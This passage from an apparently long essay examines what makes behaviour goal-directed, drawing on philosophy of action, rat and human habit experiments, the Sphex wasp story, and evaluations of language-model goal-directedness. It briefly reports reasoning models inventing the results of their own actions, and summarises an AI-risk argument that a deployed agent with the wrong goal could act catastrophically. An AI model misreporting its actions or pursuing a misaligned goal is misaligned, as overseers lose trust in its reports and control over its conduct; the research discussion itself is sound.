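3. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we consider, as in the case of Kenton's thermometer.
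4. To decide whether it has a goal, we need a principle that separates meaningful goals from meaningless ones. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
5. To decide whether it adapts, we must choose which changes in behaviour count. A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, but always the same output for the same input.
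6. These four choices make up a *reference frame*, and they are arbitrary.
7. So whether a system is an agent depends on an arbitrary choice of frame.

The fourth step has a mathematical basis. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a system's goal from its behaviour, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Researchers therefore have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple goals or the maximum-entropy assumption that MacDermott and colleagues use.

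The second step is less persuasive by itself. Someone who includes the stick and someone who leaves it out are asking about different systems, so they may get different answers. The paper anticipates this objection and also relies on the other three conditions.

The sixth step is the weakest, because having to make a choice doesn't make every choice equally good. The paper itself leaves open how to choose a frame, and suggests that one might use predictive or explanatory power. Its claims about particular conditions are also more limited than its conclusion. It claims that two plausible choices of variables disagree in *some* cases, and that *many* systems adapt in one frame but not in another. Some systems could still be agents in every plausible frame, and others in none.

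### Better and worse frames

Bennett thinks Dennett should drop the word "stance" because it suggests that we may describe things however we like. He would instead allow talk of a goal only where the goal unites behavior that no single mechanism covers. He accepts that this makes having goals a matter of degree, but adds that some things, including thermostats, have no goals at all.

Applied to chess, the rule puts the engine well above the pawn mover, and observers with different interests could agree on that.

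Some dependence on the observer remains. The length of a description depends partly on the language used, and brevity matters less to observers who can calculate more. Nozick's Martians, who can calculate far more than we can, would gain little from describing the engine by its goal. Dennett and Bennett can reply that the pattern is there whether or not the Martians need it, but how one weighs simplicity against accuracy will still affect whether borderline cases such as thermostats count as having goals.

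One could try to use a system's history, rather than the observer's choice, to settle which goal it has. Bennett reports Dennett's view that we can't tell what an animal thinks without knowing what evolution designed it to do. Suppose an animal snaps at flies and occasionally catches a piece of bark of the same size. Its behaviour fits both the goal of catching flies and the goal of catching small objects. Its evolutionary history would favour flies, since flies fed its ancestors. Bennett objects that people ascribed thoughts and wants to animals for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution. He thinks these ascriptions depend on how the animal behaves, and would behave, in different environments.

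Looking inside a system may not settle which goal it has either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that a network can realise the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable from inside. The experiment supports this only weakly because, as they concede, the fault may lie in the program that read the numbers. They also give an argument that doesn't depend on the experiment. A mouse may learn to search for cheese while being aware only that it is looking for something yellow. Its goal then depends partly on what the yellow things around it are.

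They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reveals only the relation between a system and the framework used to model it. This is right about a single score, as the table for the two chess programs shows. But the scores can still be informative, because once we have fixed the goal and the situations, anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same numbers, and we can test the predictions on behaviour nobody has seen yet.

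### Why the predictions should keep working

In a comment on jbkjr's post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that the intentional stance is a good account of what people mean by agency but leaves out what matters for arguments about AI risk. According to those arguments, an AI system may behave in a new and catastrophic way once deployed, because it is an agent with the wrong goal. If being an agent just means being reliably predictable from the intentional stance, then we know only that the system has been predictable in the circumstances observed so far, none of which involved human extinction. Shah asks why the predictions should still hold in circumstances where they imply extinction. To answer this, he looks to other evidence, such as how the system works inside, what kinds of behaviour its training tends to produce, and how past trends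 are likely to continue.

jbkjr replied that we can build the requirement into the definition, so that a system is an agent only if the intentional stance also predicts it in unfamiliar circumstances. We would then need further assumptions about its internal workings to explain why the predictions carry over, but these would supplement the intentional stance and not replace it. Shah agreed.

Under the stricter definition, watching a system succeed in familiar conditions is no longer enough to establish that it is an agent, because that claim now covers conditions nobody has observed. Dennett's reason for trusting the intentional stance has the same limit. In his 1971 paper, he imagines strange creatures on a distant planet and argues that we could predict them by ascribing goals if natural selection had shaped them, because they would then respond suitably to at least some of the more common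 events in their environment. That gives us a reason to expect goal-directed behaviour in the conditions they evolved in, but for rare or new conditions we would need to know more about the creatures themselves.

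## Experiments that tell goal-directed behaviour from habit and reflex

Researchers can create unfamiliar situations in the laboratory by changing one fact after an animal or a person has learned to do something, then observing the response before the subject can learn anything new. Such experiments can test any of the three conditions for goal-oriented reactions: the response varies with the goal relation while the kind of input stays fixed, it remains suitable when the kind of input varies, and the variation in response serves the goal. Most experiments test only one or two.

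### Turning left or going west

Many early psychologists thought that a rat runs through a maze by a chain of reflexes, in which the sight and feel of each part of the maze triggers a movement that brings the rat to the next part. Leising and Blaisdell attribute this view to John Watson, the founder of behaviourism. *Place vs. Response Learning* contrasts it with purposive behaviourism, the view that rats form expectations about where the food is and infer from them what to do. Edward Tolman was the best-known defender of purposive behaviourism.

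A plus-shaped maze can separate the two views, as *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* explains. Suppose a rat always starts in the south arm and always finds food at the end of the west arm. It may have learned to turn left at the crossing, or that the food is in the west. If the experimenter then starts the rat in the north arm, it will turn left into the east arm, away from the food, if it learned the turn, and right into the west arm if it learned the place.

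In *Studies in spatial learning. II. Place learning versus response learning* (1946), Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish trained two groups of eight rats, using two starting points throughout training. According to Hanover College's *Cognitive Psychology*, one group had to make the same turn from either start, so the location of the food changed with the start. The other group always found the food in the same place, so they had to turn opposite ways from the two starts. All eight rats in this second group were running without errors within eight trials. None of the rats that had to repeat a turn learned as quickly, and five still hadn't learned after 72 trials.

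The place group met the first condition if we count the turn as the response, because the rats reached the same crossing each time and turned left or right depending on where the food was. They met the second if we count the choice of arm as the response, because they chose the correct arm from either side. But they had practised from both sides, so they could have memorised two rules, one for each start. This is unlikely because they learned quickly, and two rules should be harder to learn than one.

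The experiment is less informative about how the rats recognised the place. In a companion paper, *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish defined "expects food at location L" in terms of behaviour. Roughly, a hungry rat expects this if, when its usual path is blocked, it takes whichever other path points straight at L. After four days of training, 36% of their rats took the most direct path, and they attributed the other choices to too little training. But the only light in the room was a five-watt bulb just behind the food, and Williams recounts that critics replied that the rats had run towards the light. The bulb has the same role as the lamp beside the chessboard, which lit up whenever the queen was under threat. To find out whether the rats were heading for the light or for the food's location, someone would have to move the bulb away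 from the food.

Whether a rat goes to the place also depends on how long it has trained. Mark Packard and James McGaugh (1996) trained rats from only one starting point, then tested them from the opposite side. After about a week of training, most rats went to the place where the food had been, but after two weeks most repeated the turn they had learned. The researchers then numbed the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, in some of the rats with longer training, and these rats went to the place again. So after longer training the rats still had the information about where the food was, but it normally no longer controlled what they did.

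### Spoiling the food

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food pellets seems to press in order to get them. However, each pellet may simply have strengthened a connection between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing. To separate these explanations, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) changed the value of the food after the rats had learned to press. The procedure, called *outcome devaluation*, went as follows:

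1. The rats earned one type of pellet by pressing a lever. They also received another type whatever they did.
2. With the lever out of reach, the rats ate one of the two types and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Some came to dislike the pellets they had worked for, and the others came to dislike the free ones.
3. The rats had access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced any pellets.

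Rats pressed less if they now disliked the pellets they had earned than if they disliked the free pellets. Both groups had been ill, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference.

The last step must leave out the food. If pressing still produced pellets, a rat might press, taste something unpleasant and gradually stop because the bad taste had weakened the connection between lever and movement, without ever having known what pressing led to. When no pellets arrive, pressing has no new bad result for the rat to learn from. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that the change in value should then affect pressing directly only if the animal knows that pressing produces the food and can judge the food by its current needs. Any rat will eventually slow down if pressing produces nothing, so the result depends on comparing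 the two groups.

This is a good test of the first condition, because the lever and the box look the same as before and only the value of the food that pressing used to bring has changed. If the rats' goal is to get food they like, pressing less serves that goal, so they meet the third condition too. The experiment doesn't test the second condition, because the rats never have to recognise the opportunity in a new form or get the food by another movement.

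A rat that goes on pressing could still have a goal. Suppose it wants pellets to appear, whether or not it likes eating them. Spoiling their taste wouldn't affect that goal. Another procedure, *contingency degradation*, leaves the food as attractive as ever but makes pressing pointless. For example, suppose that food has a 5% chance of arriving in any second when the rat presses and never arrives otherwise. The effect of pressing is

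P(food | press) − P(food | no press) = 0.05 − 0 = 0.05

The experimenter then gives free food with a 5% chance in every second without a press, so that food is as likely without a press as with one. Food still follows presses as often as before, so if reward only strengthened a connection, the rat should go on pressing. Rats with moderate training press less. They might do so because they are full or busy eating, so experimenters have also trained rats to earn two foods with two different responses and then given away only one of the foods. The rats cut back mainly on the response that earned the free food.

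Contingency degradation is the closest laboratory equivalent of the futility check in Kenton's procedure, which disconnects a choice from its effects and checks whether the policy changes. It also tests the first condition, by changing what the response achieves rather than the value of the result. But the rat has to learn of the change through experience, so the test measures how it learns as well as what it already knows.

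Adams (1982) found that practice can change the outcome of the devaluation test. Rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed less once they had come to dislike the pellets, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as rats that still liked them. Psychologists call this a *habit*, behaviour that the situation triggers whatever its result is now worth. In the rats that had earned 500 pellets, pressing had become a mere reaction under this report's definition, although it had begun as a goal-oriented one and the movement looked the same throughout training.

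Long training does not always have this effect, even in rats. De Wit and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats trained with a choice of two responses stayed sensitive to the value of the food however long they practised. Rats also become less sensitive to the food's value when food becomes available after varying intervals of time than when it depends on the number of presses. So an observer can't infer from repetition alone that an action has become a habit.

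### Looking for the same shift in people

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who walks up to the door he has used for years, although he knows that builders have closed it. When he notices his mistake, he heads for another door. Most people will recognise the experience, but researchers have found it surprisingly hard to produce habits in people in the laboratory just by giving them more practice.

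In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to have produced habits in people through longer training. They taught 31 people to press buttons for two snacks, training some for one day and others for three, and then let each person eat one of the snacks until they were sick of it. After three days of training, people kept pressing for the snack they no longer wanted. De Wit calculated that the effect was so large that a repeat with only 16 people should have had an 80% chance of finding it again.

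De Wit and colleagues tried five times with larger groups, twice with Tricomi's own task:

| Task | People | Amount of training | How the result lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | The experimenter disconnected one electrode |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | The experimenter removed one earpiece |
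| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per signal, for the same people | Some coins now cost points |
| Press a button for snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses on average | People ate their fill of one snack |
| Press a button for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses on average | People ate their fill of one snack |

In all five experiments, people responded less when the result had lost its value, and more practice didn't reliably weaken this effect. In the shock experiment, responses to the signal for the disconnected electrode fell by 74 percentage points, while responses to the other signal fell by only 2. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of practice (p = 0.062), but the people who had practised most were, if anything, more sensitive to the loss of value than those who had practised a medium amount. In the last three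 experiments, the data favoured a model without the predicted effect of training by about four to one.

People in the Amsterdam experiment also rated how automatic their presses had felt. Those with three days of training agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to". Yet their presses still depended on whether they wanted the snack. They seem to have pursued a goal with hardly any thought, unlike the people in Grace's examples, who think hard without pursuing one.

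These failures don't show that people lack habits. In all five experiments, people continued some responses for results that had lost their value. Three days of training may also be too short to form a habit; De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average. They also reminded people each day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want more of a snack, whereas Tricomi gave that instruction only on the first day. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder to keep their goals in mind.

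Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, ran the experiment outside the laboratory, using a phone game with 133 people. At any time of day, players could fly a spaceship to a planet to look for gold worth real money. Each visit cost one unit of gold, and about one in three yielded 15 units. On the third day for one group and the tenth for two others, the game showed a message that the player's warehouse was full, so visits could only lose money for the rest of that day.

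In Gera's statistical model, visits fell by an estimated 88% from the previous day after short training, but by only 77% and 72% in the two groups with long training. So most of the response still depended on its value, even in the groups that showed more habit.

The result is also less secure than those percentages suggest. Gera and colleagues scored how far each person had adjusted, and the average was 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long training, which is no real difference. The scores after long training did seem to come from two subgroups, one that adjusted and one that largely didn't, and if so, the group average describes few people well.

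*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses after only about an hour of practice, but the researchers had to exclude around half the participants in one version of the experiment and 30% in another. They have not yet tested whether this behaviour is closely related to people's everyday habits.

A person who clearly fails to adjust may have a strong habit or a weak ability to act on a goal, and De Wit and colleagues point out that the devaluation test alone can't tell these apart. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often fail the test, which psychologists had taken as a sign of unusually strong habits. But in one study, patients' performance was related to how well they knew what each response produced, not to how well they knew which response went with each signal. That suggests a problem with pursuing the goal. *Kicking the habit* (2018) raises a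 different doubt. It reports other tests of seemingly habitual behaviour, which showed that people knew about outcomes that could have been guiding it.

Outside the laboratory, the surroundings seem to matter a lot. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people who often ate popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn there than people who rarely did. In a meeting room, the strength of their popcorn habit didn't predict how much stale popcorn they ate. The experimenters changed the surface kind of the input, from a cinema to a meeting room, while the popcorn was equally bad in both. The habit was therefore a response to the cinema, or to something that goes with it, since people with the habit could take account of the taste elsewhere.

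### The wasp at the burrow

The most famous example of mindless repetition in an animal comes from a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. In the usual version, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to inspect. She then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. She supposedly does this every time someone moves the cricket. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularised the story as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent until somebody interferes with it.

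If the story is accurate, the inspection fails the first condition. The cricket at the entrance is the same kind of input each time, but if the wasp has just inspected the burrow, doing so again doesn't help her store the cricket. A goal-oriented response would take that into account.

Fred Keijzer, a philosopher of cognitive science, compared the story with the original observations in *The Sphex Story* (2013). The story goes back to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who in 1879 described moving one wasp's cricket 40 times and seeing her inspect the burrow every time. But when Fabre tried this on wasps from another colony, they dragged the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions. Later studies, up to one by Jane Brockmann in 1985, also gave mixed results. Keijzer concludes that the evidence never supported the endless repetition in the popular version, which cognitive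 scientists continued to retell.

The wasp isn't a clean example of a mere reaction. Some wasps break off the routine, which they wouldn't do if a cricket at the entrance always triggered an inspection. This doesn't show that they have worked out that another inspection is useless, since repeated handling might simply weaken the urge to inspect. We would also need to know what the inspection does for the wasp before calling it pointless. If she uses it to check for intruders, a cricket that has moved by itself might be a good reason to look again.

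Each time Fabre moved the cricket, even his most persistent wasp found it and brought it back to the entrance. This response fits a goal, because she adjusted her path to the cricket's new position, as the second condition requires. But she also repeated the inspection each time. Since the two responses differ, it is better to apply the criterion to each response than to the whole animal.

### Stacking blocks

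Researchers have recently begun to run similar tests on language models, programs that generate text and can act by writing commands. These researchers state the goal in the instructions, whereas psychologists have to infer a rat's goal. But their tests have a problem that devaluation avoids, because a model that does badly may be failing to pursue the goal or may be unable to do the task.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring a model's abilities first. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

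GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Each term is an average over many attempts. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of what it can do, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement has a random error of about 10%, so repeated measurements give a better estimate. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate a block's height. Everitt and colleagues use its errors there to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the building task. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's actual ones 16.5 cm. Its score is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its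 poor measurements allow.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with each of three numbers of blocks. Most models scored below 1 on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with close to full scores. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. The models ranked in much the same order across the four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable about each model.

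This test checks the first and third conditions together. The blocks have the same names in every run, but their heights change at random. A program that always stacked block A on block B would perform at chance on average, scoring about 0. To score higher, a model has to vary its choice of blocks with their heights in a way that makes the tower taller.

A low score is harder to interpret. The models may have had other goals from their training, such as keeping answers short, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and note that people and animals also weigh a task against saving energy. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when they told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement didn't close the gap. They also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often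 invented the results of their own actions. We can therefore infer little from the scores about the much stronger systems that have appeared since.

Persistence is another possible sign of a goal, but it can mislead. Everitt and colleagues counted how many times each model measured a block when the model was free to stop. Some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same command, and the count alone could not show whether a model was stuck or deliberately trying to be accurate. A count of the wasp's inspections has the same limitation.

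### Broken servers and a useless key

Gervais and Nay's test of persistence in *The Phantom Agent* makes mere repetition easier to recognise. Their interest is legal, since courts often infer a person's intent from how they respond to obstacles. They asked an AI agent to build a small web server that checks who is using it, and introduced up to four kinds of fault while it worked, such as missing software or a damaged settings file. Over 50 trials, they recorded whether the agent tried new methods, repeated failed ones, gave up, or replaced the goal with another.

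The agent never replaced the goal. It almost never just repeated a failed command, and it sometimes switched to another programming language or wrote its own versions of parts it couldn't install. It completed the task more often when all four faults were present than when the faults were mild. Gervais and Nay suggest that severe faults forced it to abandon its original approach, while milder ones led it to keep patching that approach.

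The experiment mainly checks the second condition, because the obstacles vary while the goal stays the same. It resembles William James's test, in which Romeo passes by climbing the wall, while the iron filings fail. But the experimenters didn't change the value of the result. To do what Adams and Dickinson did, they would have to let the agent learn halfway through that nobody needed the server any more, without telling it to stop. An agent that carried on regardless would still have a record of zero goal changes. So persistence across 50 trials can't show whether the agent was building the server for some further purpose or only completing an instruction.

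There are also reasons to treat the result as preliminary. Gervais and Nay give few figures apart from the zero. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, designed and ran the experiments and did the first evaluation of the results, all with little human guidance. Gervais and Nay stress that the trials cover only certain kinds of persistence in a controlled setting.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, come closer to the methods of animal psychology. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid with walls to reach a goal square, moving one step at a time. They gave it a complete map at every step. They tested five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten grids for each combination and ten attempts at each grid.

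Then they rotated each grid by 90 degrees, reflected it, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes alter the correct moves but not the difficulty, much like starting a rat from the other side of Tolman's maze. Performance did not differ significantly, so the model was not relying on a preference for, say, moving up and to the right. That supports the second condition, at least for these changes. Larger grids and more walls lowered the model's accuracy, but a harder problem would do that to almost any system with a goal.

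In one version of a further experiment, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key first. It did so and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. In another version, there was no door and the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. Three quarters of its few wrong moves were towards the key.

The two versions directly test the first condition, with the key as the surface kind of the input and its usefulness as the goal relation. If the versions are equally common, the pickup rates of 100% and 17% give an I(A;R|K) of about 0.65 bits. A perfectly goal-oriented response would score 1, and a fixed habit of collecting keys would score 0. So the response depends mostly on whether the key helps, but the model also has some tendency to pick up keys it doesn't need. The same tendency appeared when the model had two equally short routes and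 a useless key lay on one of them. It picked up the key in 67% of attempts, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it were indifferent to the key.

Arghal and colleagues don't show why the model detours to the key. It may have learned from games and stories that keys are worth collecting, which would make the detour something like a habit. Or it may be taking an easy precaution in case there is a door, though that would be a poor reason because the complete map shows none.

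They also recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, with approximate positions for the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Some moves that look like failures to pursue the goal when compared only with the real grid may therefore be sensible moves based on a mistaken map.

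## Whether goal-oriented response is enough for agency, or needed for it

The experiments with levers, mazes and grids test whether a particular response is goal-oriented. They don't settle whether anything with such responses is an agent, and the thermostat is the usual reason for doubt. Suppose the goal is a room at about 68 degrees. Let K be the weather outside, R whether the room is too cold, and A whether the switch is open or closed. On two equally cold days, the switch closes if the room has cooled and stays open if someone has lit a fire. It closes at the same indoor temperature in a frost and on a mild day, and this keeps the room near 68. The thermostat therefore meets all three conditions for goal-oriented reactions. Unlike the rock in the bowl, it also has a signal that can be wrong.

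If those conditions were enough for agency, the thermostat would be an agent. Most philosophical accounts of agency require something more, but disagree about what.

### Beliefs, desires and a climber's grip

On the standard theory of action, which developed from Davidson's work, something is an intentional action if the agent's mental states cause it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar. If she pressed the switch because she wanted light and believed that pressing it would provide light, she turned on the light intentionally but alerted the burglar unintentionally. On this theory, an agent is a being whose beliefs, desires and intentions can cause its movements in this way.

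The theory adds to the relational criterion a requirement that the response be caused by states that represent the goal and the means of reaching it. Anscombe and Davidson also required a capacity to use the contents of such states as premises in practical reasoning. A thermostat lacks this capacity. Even if we say that its dial represents the goal and its metal strip the temperature, nothing in it reasons from these to a conclusion about what to do.

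A chess engine comes closer to meeting the theory's conditions. It stores the position, assigns numbers to possible results and uses both to select a move. Someone who follows Dennett would ascribe beliefs and desires to it. For realists about mental states, the answer depends on whether the stored numbers represent anything for the engine, and they have no agreed test for this. Davidson would exclude the engine either way, because he requires language. A bacterium does not meet the conditions on the usual reading of the theory, but a person does.

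The Encyclopedia also describes a less demanding reading, on which the theory covers only intentional agency and allows for simpler kinds. On that reading, the thermostat could still be an agent of a simpler kind even though it has no beliefs.

The theory has its own problem with the words "in the right way". Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on his rope, and intends to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens involuntarily. His mental states have caused the movement he intended, but he hasn't performed an action.

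The relational criterion can help here. Suppose the other man's rope were clipped to the climber's belt, so that the climber had to undo the clip to get rid of him. The thought would presumably unnerve the climber just as much, and his hands would loosen on whatever they were holding, although this would no longer serve his purpose. His hands loosen because the idea shocks him, whatever his goal requires. The same test works for a nephew who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. On the way he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew would have hit the pedestrian whoever it was. So goal-oriented response may be part of what makes the causation "right", even if it isn't sufficient for agency.

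### The spider's legs

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that causal theories identify an action by what came before it rather than by what the agent is doing while it happens. The lecture notes *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* quote his 1978 statement of the problem as the contrast between "what an agent does" and "what merely happens to him". He answered that a movement is an action if it is under the agent's *guidance*, meaning that some mechanism is ready to correct its course and we can identify the agent with that mechanism. The agent needn't correct anything. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but the car is still under the driver's guidance.

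Frankfurt's best-known example compares a spider walking with a spider whose legs make similar movements because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Only the first spider is doing the walking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of action contrasts such low-level activity with coughing, sneezing and thrashing about in a seizure, in which a person is usually passive.

*Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents Frankfurt's view as an alternative to causal theories. The spider is supposed to show why we need an alternative, since it acts without intentions. The lecture notes raise the question of whether we can be sure that spiders have no intentions. If spiders do have intentions, the example is no longer a problem for Davidson, though guidance could still better explain what the spider loses when the boy controls its legs.

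Guidance adds a question to the relational criterion, namely whose reaction it is. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen. The widening varies with the light and helps the person see, so it may well meet the three conditions. Frankfurt held that it is purposive but that the person doesn't guide it. So a goal-oriented reaction in part of a system is not enough to make the whole system the agent of that reaction.

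Frankfurt's condition works well for a person, who guides her steps but not the widening of her pupils. It is harder to apply to a thermostat, which is nothing more than its correcting mechanism. The condition doesn't settle whether the thermostat guides the switch or whether there is nothing there to do any guiding. The chess engine raises the same difficulty. It recalculates its plan after each of the opponent's moves, which looks like guidance, but we would need a reason to distinguish the engine from the part of it that does the recalculating. A bacterium seems more like the spider, since it is a whole organism that corrects its own course, but explaining why being a whole organism should matter requires an account of what makes something a whole.

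### Norms that a system sets for itself

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, offer such an account. They give three conditions, and hold that together these are necessary and sufficient for agency:

- *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
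- *Normativity*: the system regulates what happens according to a norm that it generates or has made its own, and that it can fail to meet.

On one account, individuality comes from a network of processes in which each one depends on at least one other and makes at least one other possible. Any of these processes would run down if it were cut off from the network. In a cell, chemical reactions build a membrane that keeps the reactions going. A clock's parts also hold together, but what belongs to it "as a clock" depends on what people use it for.

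Individuality isn't enough for agency. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, proposes a mathematical definition of individuality, in which an entity is a pattern whose every part makes all the other parts more probable. He points out that soap bubbles, which nobody thinks are agents, also have this property.

The asymmetry condition concerns cases like that of a diver and a person who has slipped off a cliff. Once both are in the air, gravity and air resistance dominate what happens to them, as they would for a rock. If S is the state of the falling body and E the state of its surroundings, each changes in a way that depends on both:

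dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)

The difference comes just before the fall. The diver's muscles change a condition of the interaction, p, from standing on solid ground to falling freely:

Δp = H(S), for a short time T

Barandiaran and colleagues call this *modulation*. They prefer it to requiring that the system supply the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and controls its course with tiny wing movements.

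Each condition excludes something that the other two would allow. A cell that takes in water by passive osmosis is an individual, and the result may be good for it, but the cell isn't the source of the exchange. Similarly, a kitten isn't the agent when its mother warms it. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they aren't governed by any norm of hers.

The norms arise because a living system can fall apart. It continues only if its processes run in certain ways, so some outcomes are failures for the system itself, whereas no outcome is a failure for a planet. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, generalises the contrast, arguing that in agents actions replace events, norms replace laws, and goals replace equilibria. On this view, the rock at the bottom of the bowl has reached an equilibrium, not a goal.

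On this account, the thermostat isn't an agent, because the householder chose 68 degrees and the metal strip will last just as long if the room freezes. The chess engine isn't one either, because its continued existence doesn't depend on its moves. A bacterium that swims towards food qualifies as an agent. It detects changes in the concentration of a chemical and alters how often its flagella, the filaments that drive it, reverse their rotation, which over time tends to take it to where there is more of the chemical. However, *Defining Agency* uses a more specific example, in which the swimming depends on the bacterium's metabolism. If a bacterium pursued a chemical whether or not it could use the chemical, its response would be a mere reaction under the relational criterion, because it would depend on the surface kind of the input.

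People also qualify as agents, but staying alive can't be the only norm, since losing at chess doesn't threaten most players' survival. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by saying that habits and social practices can also form self-sustaining networks with their own norms. On their view, life is therefore sufficient for agency, at least where a living thing has to regulate its interactions with its surroundings, but it isn't necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the account more narrowly, as requiring metabolism, and infers that no artificial system could meet it. *Defining Agency* doesn't support that inference, because it requires only organisation that resembles metabolism in the relevant way and leaves open whether people could build it.

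Some biologists doubt that organisms set norms for themselves. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist interviewed in Quanta Magazine, accepts that organisms are goal-directed but thinks natural selection explains this. He says the goal is whatever aspect of fitness the behaviour serves, and the claim that an organism devises its own goals can't be tested unless the organism can report on its mental states. The essay replies that a hare running from a fox didn't have that goal until the fox appeared. This shows that goals can arise during an animal's life, but not that the hare devised the goal, since a thermostat also starts to correct the temperature only when the room cools.

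Sonia Sultan, a biologist who defends the concept of agency, avoids that problem by claiming less. She and two colleagues define agency as a living system's capacity to contribute to its own persistence by regulating its structures and activities in response to the conditions it meets. This definition does not imply conscious desire, and researchers can test for the capacity it describes. It is close to the account in *Defining Agency*, without the claim that the system sets its own norms.

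### Control that has to be learned

Tim Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, starts from the idea that an agent must have control, meaning that it must own the mechanism behind its behaviour. He argues that a system comes to own such a mechanism only by learning, and says that people are therefore not agents at birth.

He illustrates this with a small learning program that plays a game against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow and then moves one step left or right, and the program blocks the attack if it moves the same way. At first the arrows mean nothing to the program. In the simplest version, each link from an arrow to a move has a weight of 1, and each successful block adds 1 to the link that produced it. The chance of moving right after a right arrow is

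w(right) / (w(right) + w(left))

which is 1/2 at the start. After nine successful blocks it is 10/11, or about 91%.

Räz compares three versions of the program. The first has the correct moves wired in and plays perfectly from the start, but he denies that it is an agent because its designers settled everything it does. The second moves at random and never learns, and he doesn't count it as an agent either. The third learns. In its first rounds it is no better than the random version, but after training its probabilities are neither random nor chosen by the designers, and Räz regards its moves as very rudimentary actions. He grants that it has little freedom, because the designers also chose its learning rule and most of its structure.

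This adds a required history to the relational criterion. An adult person passes, but the thermostat has no such history and fails. A chess engine would also fail if its programmers wrote all its rules for judging positions, but one that learned to judge them through training might qualify in the same rudimentary way as Räz's program. A bacterium probably fails too. Its swimming depends on how the concentration has just changed, but Räz holds that depending on the past isn't enough for control.

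The wired-in program gives us good reason to reject perfect performance as a test of agency, but it is less clear that agency depends on a program's past. Suppose an engineer copies the trained program's weights of 10 and 1 into a new program with the same learning rule. The two programs will now behave and work in the same way and learn equally well from whatever comes next, but only the original learned its moves. Räz could answer, as Block did about his look-up machine, that the copy's responses belong to someone else. But the copy's next hundred lessons would be its own, and it is hard to see why its moves should become actions only gradually after that.

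Another of Räz's examples suggests an alternative. After 250 rounds, the attacker's arrows start to point the wrong way before each move. The wired-in program then fails every time and never recovers. A learning program can recover, and does so faster if its old weights fade, but fading also lowers its best possible success rate while the arrows are reliable. The new program with the copied weights would recover just as well as the original. This counterfactual test detects the ability to learn, whatever the system's history.

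### The verdict on the thermostat

The accounts disagree about almost everything except the person:

| What agency requires | Thermostat | Chess engine | Bacterium | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires that cause the action | No | Disputed | Usually no | Yes |
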